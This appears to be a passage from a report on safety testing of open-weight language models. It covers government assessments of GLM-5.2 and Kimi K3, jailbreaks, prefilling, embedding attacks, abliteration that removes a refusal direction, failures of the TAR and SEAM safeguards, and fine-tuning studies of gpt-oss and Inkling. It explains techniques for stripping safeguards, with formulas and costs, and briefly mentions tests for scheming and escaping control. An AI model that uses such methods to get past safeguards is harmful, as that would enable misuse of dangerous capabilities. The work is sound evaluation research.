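CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, which tested the bare weights, had a quite different outcome. The cyber part consisted of 30 single-message requests, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, with or without the best public jailbreak. To catch replies that complied without giving useful help, CAISI also measured how many of the keywords expected in a useful answer each reply contained. The best jailbreak tended to lower that score.

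GLM-5.2 never refused on 10 tasks that asked it to develop working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), even though each task could run to 300 turns. CAISI infers that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive hacking when nothing in the request sounds malicious. A test with only openly criminal requests would have missed this. The list of harmless requests needs the same care, because security engineers also write exploits and may be blocked by the same refusals that stop attackers.

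In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, although less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI ran the American models with their providers' filters on and GLM-5.2 without any filters, because that is how people normally use them. The comparison therefore shows what users of each model can get, but not whether Z.ai's refusal training is worse than that of its American rivals. CAISI scored the biology answers for compliance and detail and did not check whether they were correct.

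### Testing before the weights are public

The results would be most useful before a model's weights are released, when outside testers are least likely to have them. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23.

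The testers ran only some of their cyber tests, "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which the assessment does not describe further. They almost certainly worked through a hosted version, because AISI, the British institute, wrote at the time that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open models once its weights were public.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on the exploit benchmark, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The testers also had it attack a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying in either test.

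The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability was based only on the exploit benchmark, so it was less certain than the estimates for other models. The published results do not cover biology, chemistry or altered weights, and they include no success rates for harmful requests with or without a jailbreak. The testers had versions of the American closed models with the providers' filters switched off, but they do not report whether Moonshot offered them such a version of Kimi K3.

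Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The assessment had appeared only four days before the planned release date, which left little time to fix anything it found. Concordia published its report on DeepSeek more than three months after the company released the model. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent, another Chinese company, had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release in November 2026. A developer that wants outside results in time for its release decision has to give testers either the weights or a filter-free version of the service weeks before the release date.

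### How the test misleads

Testers can miss a capability if they make too few attempts. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten tries. If its true success rate is 10%, a team that tried only three times would see no successes 73% of the time, and might report that the model could not do it.

Short lists of requests cause a similar problem. If a model fulfils none of n requests, the highest true rate r that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, satisfies:

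(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r is roughly 3/n

If 30 requests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 requests with no failures. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that helps testers use a limited budget well by continuing tests where the results are still uncertain and stopping them where they are precise enough.

Attackers can also repeat a request. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 2%, 100 attempts give an 87% chance of success. Account controls can stop repeated attempts on a hosted service but not on downloaded weights. A report on the bare weights should therefore give the success rate after many attempts as well as after one.

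A judge that mistakes refusals for harmful answers can inflate the measured success rate. Suppose a model truly fulfils 2% of requests, and the judge correctly flags 90% of harmful answers but also flags 5% of refusals. The measured rate is 0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98%, or 6.7%, and most of the apparent successes are mistakes. If the judge makes more of these mistakes on one side of the comparison, for instance by marking filter messages as harmful, the measured gap between the hosted service and the bare weights will be wrong. Subject experts can check for this by scoring a sample from each side without knowing which side it came from. CAISI's separate score for detail also helps, although a detailed answer can still be wrong.

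Neither FAR.AI nor CAISI states the language of its requests. Refusal training relies on examples, and a developer probably has far fewer in Swahili than in English, so a model that refuses reliably in one language may not in another. Because anyone can download the weights, testers should repeat at least part of the list in several languages, including some that few people use online. They should also check that the judge works in each language.

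**A low compliance rate on direct requests doesn't prove that a model is safe.** Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Moonshot's later model Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they wrote the start of the model's answer, using the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

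GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks better than either company's model, but CAISI still calls its results a lower bound on misuse because they leave out abliteration and similar methods. A high attack success rate on the bare weights is therefore enough to show that the refusals will not hold after release, while a low rate shows only that the text prompts in this test did not get past them.

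## Testing embedding and activation access

A model that resists every text prompt in a test may still answer an attacker who uses embedding or activation access. Attacks at both levels require no training and can take very few resources. Most research on protecting open-weight models concentrates on fine-tuning, as Tse and colleagues note. This focus can miss effective attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) show that editing a protected model's internals raised its rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 2% to 73%.

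### Why vectors can do what words cannot

The embeddings of real tokens are separate points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a text of a given length can combine them in only finitely many ways. Because each layer applies a fixed function, those texts can produce only finitely many activation patterns. An attacker with embedding access can also input any point between the token embeddings.

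Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved a related result for activation edits. Under practical assumptions, an edit almost surely puts the model into an internal state that no prompt can reproduce. The proof doesn't rule out a text jailbreak that gets the same answer, because different internal states can lead to the same answer. Mishra and colleagues conclude that an easy activation attack is not evidence that a prompt could do the same, and that evaluators should keep the two kinds of test separate.

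Activation edits can imitate prompts more readily. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) considers a single attention head, the part of a layer that gathers information from earlier tokens. For any token someone adds to a prompt, some edit to an existing token's activation gives the head the same output. The edit depends on the rest of the text, so one fixed vector would not work for every prompt.

Harmless experiments in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) suggest how much the restriction to real words matters. The researchers looked for an input that would make a model answer in German. When they replaced 20 ordinary tokens with 20 free vectors, two small models answered in German on 29 and 28 of 30 prompts, more than with real tokens. When they aimed for an internal effect twice as strong, one of the models fell to 21 of 30 because it often returned nothing. A tester who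 makes an attack too strong could therefore mistake its failure for a working safeguard.

The other experiment, in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026), used trained input vectors to make one model imitate a specialist "teacher" model in mathematics. The vectors closed 87% of the gap between the two models' predictions, mainly by making the first model check its intermediate results. Written instructions to check its work closed at most about 2%. This comparison favours the vectors, because the researchers optimised them but tried only a few written instructions. Looking up the nearest word to each vector did not reveal what the vector had learned, so someone inspecting such an input cannot expect to read its purpose.

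### From embedding attacks to the refusal direction

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) drew attention to embedding access in *Soft Prompt Threats*, at a time when most jailbreak research dealt with text. They kept the weights fixed and searched for extra input vectors that made a model start its answer by agreeing. On Llama 2 7B, vectors built on a quarter of the requests worked on up to 93.6% of the rest, compared with 88.8% for a short fine-tuning run. They scored success by checking for stock refusal phrases, so a nonsensical answer could count as a success.

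Later attacks are simpler. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* an attack that needs little compute and eventually drew unsafe answers from each of six small models to all 100 requests in a public benchmark. Two of the models already answered nearly all of the requests when asked directly.

Activation attacks became much easier to understand after Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A direction in activation space is a particular mixture of the thousands of numbers in an activation. If x is an activation and r is a direction of length 1, the product x · r measures how strongly x points along r, and removing the direction means subtracting that part:

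x′ = x − (x · r) r

In a toy model whose activations have two numbers, the first might represent the topic of a request and the second whether to refuse. Removing the refusal direction changes an activation of (2, 5) to (2, 0), which keeps the topic and erases the refusal signal. In a real model, the refusal direction involves all the numbers in the activation, but the arithmetic is the same.

The reason refusal lines up in this way is less certain. Refusal training teaches a model to give nearly the same reply to requests that otherwise have little in common, such as one about fraud and one about explosives. A shared internal signal that later layers can detect would be an efficient way to do that.

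Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, which sharply reduced their refusals of harmful requests. The computing cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

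The edited models mostly kept their scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic. They did consistently worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, perhaps because some of its questions come close to subjects that models refuse. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They also found that one text jailbreak, tested on one small model, worked by suppressing the same internal signal, so at least some text attacks weaken the signal that abliteration removes.

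*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two findings from 2025 that complicate the idea of a single refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can suppress refusal without removing the signal that marks the request as harmful.

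*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and replies that a request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction in activation space, and the directions for related kinds were closer together. Steering along any of them had a similar effect: when the model wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, it also refused fewer harmful ones. But removing a direction left other components of refusal in place.

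If a model still refuses after a tester has removed one direction, the refusals may therefore depend on components that the test left alone.

### Kuo and colleagues' test of two safeguards

The policy paper *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) a promising safeguard for open-weight models. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that its refusals survive real ones. Kuo and colleagues examined TAR together with SEAM, which is meant to make a model destroy itself if fine-tuned on harmful data.

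SEAM works through gradients. A gradient shows how the model's error on some text changes as its weights change, and a step of training moves the weights against it. Let g_H be the gradient for harmful text and g_B the gradient for ordinary text. An attacker who takes a training step of size η on harmful text then changes the error on ordinary text by about

−η (g_B · g_H)

Normally the gradients for harmful text and other text point in similar directions, so learning one kind does little damage to the other. SEAM trains the model until they point in opposite directions. Their dot product is then negative, so each step toward harmful answers increases the model's error on everything else.

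This defence works only if the attacker trains the model. If the knowledge is still in the weights, abliteration or prefilling might extract it without triggering the self-destruction.

Kuo and colleagues tried both attacks on three versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the ordinary model, one with SEAM and one with TAR. They used three public lists of harmful requests and used a language model to classify each answer as harmful or not. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

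| Benchmark | Version | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | Ordinary | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | Ordinary | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
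| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM made the model refuse more often without an attack but gave little protection against abliteration. On BeaverTails, abliteration raised its compliance by 71 percentage points, about the same as the 72 points for the ordinary model. TAR resisted abliteration much better on that benchmark, but it scored only 47% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 68% for the ordinary model and 63% for SEAM. Some of TAR's apparent safety may therefore come from general damage to the model.

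Abliteration itself did little further damage. A single edit moved each version's MMLU score by 1.5 points or less.

The attacks also worked on smaller models and other families, but their ranking by success rate changed. On a small Qwen model with SEAM, prefilling succeeded on 34% of requests and abliteration on 16%, while the two together reached 63%. A tester who had tried only abliteration, which needs deeper access, would have missed most of the risk. TAR's advantage also shrank on a small Gemma model, where abliteration succeeded 76% of the time.

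*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, which seems to be an earlier version of the study, concludes that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". That is a fair description of SEAM, but TAR's results on BeaverTails suggest that its training had more than a shallow effect.

### What counts as a success

The abliteration figures are based on a generous count. Kuo and colleagues made 96 versions of the edit to the 8B model and counted a request as broken if any version gave a harmful answer. The no-attack figures involved no such search, so some of the gap might disappear if the unedited model also had 96 attempts at each request.

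They therefore repeated the test with smaller budgets, choosing versions of the edit either at random or by how well they worked on a separate set of requests. These are the success rates on BeaverTails, in percent:

| Versions tried | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at random | 4 | 5 |
| 20 at random | 39 | 19 |
| 1 chosen in advance | 58 | 6 |
| 10 chosen in advance | 70 | 15 |
| All 96 | 73 | 26 |

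An attacker doesn't need to run the whole search to get most of its benefit. Across the three benchmarks, 20 random versions recovered about two thirds of the full success rate on average, and 10 versions chosen in advance recovered 85%.

Someone who uploads a modified model normally uploads a single version, so people who download it could expect a rate of roughly 58% on such requests for the SEAM model and about 6% for the TAR model. The rates of 73% and 26% apply to attackers who make all the edits themselves and can pick out the useful answer from 96. A report on a model should give both the single-version rate and the rate across all edits, since they apply to different attacker profiles.

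Testing only one version of an attack can also be badly misleading. On HarmBench, the best version chosen in advance broke the SEAM model on only 8% of requests, while five versions reached 90%. Unless the 8% is a misprint, a tester who tried only that one version would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

Searching many versions also magnifies the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of refusals as harmful, and its mistakes were independent of each other, it would flag at least one of 96 refusals 62% of the time (1 − 0.99⁹⁶). The judge in this study was probably more accurate than that, since TAR reached only 26% on BeaverTails after 96 attempts.

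### Where the study's figures disagree

The main results and the table of smaller budgets report different success rates for abliteration against TAR, although the table's caption describes the same full search. On HarmBench, the main results report 33% and the table reports 77%. On AdvBench, the figures are 62% and 68%, respectively. The figures for TAR on BeaverTails match, as do those for SEAM on all three benchmarks.

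The 33% for the full search is inconsistent with the results for smaller budgets. Five random versions break an average of 52% of requests, and trying all 96 cannot break fewer than trying five of them. An appendix repeats the 77%, so that figure is more plausible, but only the researchers could say whether the 33% is an error or comes from another copy of the model. If 77% is right, TAR's strong resistance is limited to BeaverTails.

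Changing the judge made an even larger difference. In a separate experiment on the 8B model, with another judge and a held-out part of BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded on 98% of requests against SEAM and 83% against TAR, compared with 73% and 26% in the main results. Other details of the setup may have differed too. Abliteration beat these safeguards in every version of the experiment, but the exact success rates are much less reliable than that finding, particularly for TAR.

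### Passing a fine-tuning test does not imply passing a cheaper one

The experiment with the second judge also included fine-tuning attacks, so they can be compared directly with abliteration. TAR cut the success rate of one fine-tuning attack from 77% to 50%. A developer who ran only that test would have reported real progress, but abliteration still succeeded 83% of the time on the same safeguarded model. Kuo and colleagues also tried three other defences against fine-tuning, and all three were vulnerable to abliteration.

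This is consistent with the ranking of access levels, which compares the best possible attack at each level. TAR and SEAM make certain ways of modifying the weights harder, and abliteration modifies them in a different way.

A second study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), reached the same conclusion. It tested two kinds of tampering that require no training. One combined malicious standing instructions with prefilling, and the other removed refusal from the model's internal signals. The study applied both to Qwen3.5-9B, a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had built safety into its original training. Harmful responses increased substantially, and the paper recommends testing prompts, internal representations and weights separately before a release.

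Findings differ somewhat on whether building safety into the original training helps. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) applied abliteration to seven models trained this way and three ordinary ones. Models that had only learned to refuse were the most fragile. Those whose developers had also filtered the training data and rephrased and labelled unsafe material were partly robust. The findings on each side of the disagreement are compatible if a "partly robust" model can still show a large increase in harmful answers. A developer who has filtered the data should measure the effect rather than assume it.

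A sound test at these levels runs on the weights alone, without the developer's system prompt, which any attacker can delete. Arditi and colleagues found that abliteration of Llama 2 models succeeded several times as often without the system prompt. The tester should use the same requests and judge as in the text-only test, and give the edited and unedited models the same number of attempts.

Testers should try prefilling and abliteration separately, then together. If the combined attack is less successful than the better single attack, as it was against SEAM on AdvBench, they should report the single attack's result. They should also measure the model's general ability after each edit, so that they don't mistake a broken model for a safe one.

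Embedding attacks also need their own test. Neither Kuo and colleagues nor *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports one, so their results do not show how TAR or SEAM would respond to vectors that match no word. Hossain and colleagues include both embedding attacks and the removal of refusal directions in their shared software, so developers do not have to build either.

### Training a model to survive abliteration

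Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, the developer repeatedly simulates abliteration and adjusts the model so that the abliterated version becomes worse at producing harmful text. Simultaneous training on safe answers is meant to preserve the model's normal behaviour. Developers can add ART to a model that already has TAR or SEAM.

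The paper reports that ART reduces attack success by 10 to 20%, which in most cases means percentage points. On Gemma 3 1B, ART lowered abliteration's success from 80% to 64% with SEAM and from 76% to 55% with TAR. Success fell most on the ordinary model, from 93% to 49%, but that model's refusals of harmless instructions rose from 0% to 11%. With TAR, these refusals fell from 13.5% to 5%.

On the 8B Llama model, ART alone reduced abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% and had no effect on fine-tuning. TAR and ART together did best overall, with attack success rates of 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning. An attacker would still get harmful answers to two thirds of the requests with abliteration, which takes less compute than fine-tuning.

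The tests probably overstate how well ART works, because the attack used to test it closely resembled the one used to train it. There is evidence that refusal has several components, so an attacker might look for one that ART did not protect. Kuo and colleagues describe ART as a first attempt and expect that robust protection will require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

### What these attacks cannot show

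Embedding and activation attacks add no knowledge to a model, so they measure its compliance much better than they measure how dangerous someone could make it. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) proves part of this by showing that trained input vectors can do more than words but strictly less than full fine-tuning. The vectors cannot change how the model divides its attention among the parts of a text, so they cannot teach it a task that requires a new attention pattern.

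If a tester trains vectors to make the model produce a particular answer, the training may store that answer in the vectors, so the answer may not come from the model. Schwinn and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They searched only for vectors that made the model begin its response with an agreeable phrase that did not contain the answer.

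The original model answered 19 of 55 questions about the books correctly, and the unlearned model answered 2. The best attack, which also read candidate answers from the model's intermediate layers, recovered 17. Vectors trained on a quarter of the questions worked almost as well on the rest, which is good evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights.

The recovery is less complete than it looks, because a question counted as answered if any of the attack's many attempts was right, while the original model had one attempt. Asking the unlearned model each question 100 times, with more randomness in its replies, recovered about 28% of the answers, close to the attack's 31%. Some of these correct answers could be lucky guesses, and running the same procedure on a model that had never seen the books would show how many.

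*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes using trained input vectors to measure how close a capability is to a model's existing behaviour. If very little optimisation brings the capability out, the model could nearly do the task already. The paper acknowledges that the result depends on how well the optimisation works, so failing to bring out a capability is weak evidence that it is absent.

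These attack success rates don't show whether the harmful answers were correct. Schwinn and colleagues did not check this, and they note that forcing a model to agree might make it make up more false information. Kuo and colleagues' judge decided only whether an exchange was harmful. A developer who finds a high rate at this access level still has to give the modified model dangerous tasks and have experts grade the results.

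If the modified model fails those tasks, the knowledge is probably missing from the released weights or hard to reach in them. The developer learns little from this about how quickly someone could add the knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs examples in which a model contains no information about a set of data by a strict mathematical measure, but a single step of fine-tuning restores the lost ability.

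## Testing fine-tuning access

Fine-tuning can add knowledge to a model or draw out what it already has, so this access level needs two tests. In one, evaluators train the model to stop refusing. In the other, they train it to get better at dangerous tasks. People often call both "malicious fine-tuning", although adding skill costs far more than removing refusals.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

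A tester needs only a few examples of a model complying with harmful requests to remove refusals. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 64 examples. They graded its answers with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. The modified model scored 0.93 with the best of 30 training set-ups. Public tools handle the training, so a skilled developer could do the same alone.

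Adding skill takes much more, because the tester needs tasks whose answers software can check, data from experts in the field, and often tools such as a web browser for the model to use in training. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss against an imagined attacker who has this expertise and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has.

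Because either kind of training can raise the same benchmark score, a tester needs three measurements: the released model (s₀), the model after training that only removes refusals (s₁), and the model after skill training as well (s₂). Then:

gain from compliance = s₁ − s₀

gain from skill = s₂ − s₁

Suppose a model scores 0% as released because it refuses every question, 25% once it complies, and 31% after skill training. The skill training added only 6 percentage points, but a report that gave just the first and last scores would make it look like 31.

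### Stating an attack budget

Researchers usually state an attack's size in steps. At each step the software shows the model a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. A thousand steps could therefore mean 8,000 examples or 64,000, depending on the batch. Two formulas make budgets easier to compare:

tokens = steps × examples per step × tokens per example

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

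The second is a common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in training.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models by training them on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors (34 GPU-hours), which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour.

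The data cost far more. Its creators reported spending over $200,000 on the wider collection of texts and test questions that includes it, and that material is a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues expect that good data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert time. A budget that lists only GPU-hours would leave out most of that money and time.

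A tester can also express the budget as a share of the model's original training. The 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of the 550 billion that O'Brien and colleagues had used to train each model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume that no attacker will use a large fraction of the computing that went into the original training, since someone with that much computing could train a model without safeguards. This gives a rough upper limit for the test, and most published attacks are far below it.

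Attackers can also try many set-ups and keep the best result, so the budget should account for the number of runs. For example, forty runs at $100 each cost $4,000. As the table shows, published studies describe their budgets in such different terms that readers can hardly compare them.

| Study | Aim of the training | Size of the attack | Attacks or set-ups tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, on a 70-billion-parameter model | Remove refusals | 64 examples | 30 set-ups |
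| Tamirisa and colleagues | Recover unlearned knowledge | 500 steps by default | Up to 26 attacks |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Teach filtered knowledge | Up to 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | 4 runs |
| Wallace and colleagues | Remove refusals and add skill | An attacker with perhaps seven figures for computing | Mainly reinforcement learning, with other methods tried for hacking |

A usable statement of the fine-tuning tested would give the number of training steps, examples and tokens, the GPU-hours and type of processor, the cost in dollars, the source of the data, the number of set-ups tried and the team's experience.

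### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Few developers have published a test of this kind. Dombrowski and colleagues noted that Meta generally reports no numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for Llama. The most detailed published test is probably OpenAI's study, which it released with gpt-oss in August 2025.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, with the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They then trained separate versions for biology and for hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was too far from a dangerous level for extra training to matter.

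For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, using public and in-house data. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they added exercises in this skill. They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model from which they had removed refusals, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

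| Biology benchmark | What it tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Unwritten know-how, in multiple-choice questions | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
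| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failed experiments from protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |

On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. On ProtocolQA, the fine-tuned model scored below the expert baseline of 54%, despite the extra exercises. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

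Training the model to hack achieved much less. The model practised on 264 puzzles from "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. It had a command line and a browser, and the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions. On unseen professional-level puzzles, its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

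The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. The browser did not help much either. The fine-tuned model did not use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as waiting on slow commands or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model on successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next actions, but no alternative added more than four points.

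The model would need an estimated 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set, based on how its scores rose with repeated attempts. An attacker searching public source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's release decision depended on whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and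 colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release.

The comparison with other open-weight models is fairly convincing. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, so the other models' worst-case scores are probably higher than the ones it measured, which would mean gpt-oss adds less risk than the comparison suggests. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could bring open-weight models to High.

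The comparison with o3 is weaker support. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, points out that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, but not on ProtocolQA. The argument that gpt-oss must be below High because it did no better than o3 therefore relied heavily on that one benchmark. METR also found that an early version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

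METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight. The ninth is probably METR's request for clear criteria for what counts as High, which METR considered only partly met. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them, so outsiders cannot check how close the fine-tuned model came to them.

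OpenAI kept the review narrow by accepting only proposals that it could carry out within 14 business days and by not asking METR whether releasing the weights was wise. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and submitted its post to OpenAI for approval. It removed one reference at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change. METR also notes that the study left out the case in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result, which attackers could then use as a starting point.

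This does not justify using the 2025 results as a guide to later models. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could occasionally complete a simulated network attack without fine-tuning. The simulation was different from the one used for gpt-oss, but the kind of general ability gpt-oss lacked had clearly improved.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on July 15 that the full weights were available and that customers could already fine-tune the model on Tinker, the company's training service. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which explains the company's safety assessment of Inkling and a smaller version of the model, came out on July 31, so anyone who wanted to read it before downloading Inkling had to wait 16 days.

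Thinking Machines assessed whether releasing Inkling would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The company thought this was possible even if Inkling was no more capable than those models, so it also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful capabilities easier to use.

The company's internal tests measured what the two models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. A second set of tests covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the models as agents with tools. A third paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in text, images and audio, across 17 languages. The company says both models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models in all three areas.

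Four outside organisations had access to Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for violations of the developer's rules on general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to elicit dangerous capabilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect that it was being tested. Together, these tests covered more dangers than OpenAI's study did.

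Thinking Machines describes its fine-tuning study as an attempt to elicit worst-case capabilities, but the fine-tuning only removed refusals. The study therefore measured Inkling's existing capabilities and did not test what a well-funded team could add with further training. This is a significant gap because Thinking Machines promotes Inkling for customisation.

From all this evidence, the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. The post does not give scores or the fine-tuning study's budget, so readers cannot tell whether the study tested Inkling against a determined attack or a brief one. Being "in line with other open-weight models" is also reassuring only to the extent that those models are safe.

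Thinking Machines acknowledges it has not settled what evidence should justify a release, and promises a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping. It later offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in Tinker credits for work on open-weight safety (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*).

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Some developers hope to release models that an attacker cannot easily retrain. TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues designed for this purpose, starts with ordinary unlearning that scrambles the model's internal response to dangerous text. The developer then simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have ended worse for the attacker. The training repeats this hundreds of times. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise:

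a · average of D(attack(θ)) + b · R(θ)

D is low when the attacked model performs poorly on dangerous text, and R is low when the unattacked model still handles ordinary text well. a and b set the balance between these two aims. The choice of D matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's error, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker then recovered. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better.

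"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR, a training method meant to make safeguards withstand fine-tuning, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The test used multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, on which random guessing scores 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, while the best competing method averaged 61.3%. TAR lowered scores on ordinary knowledge by about 10.6 percentage points, averaged across three versions. A variant meant to protect refusals was much less effective. Attacks on it succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

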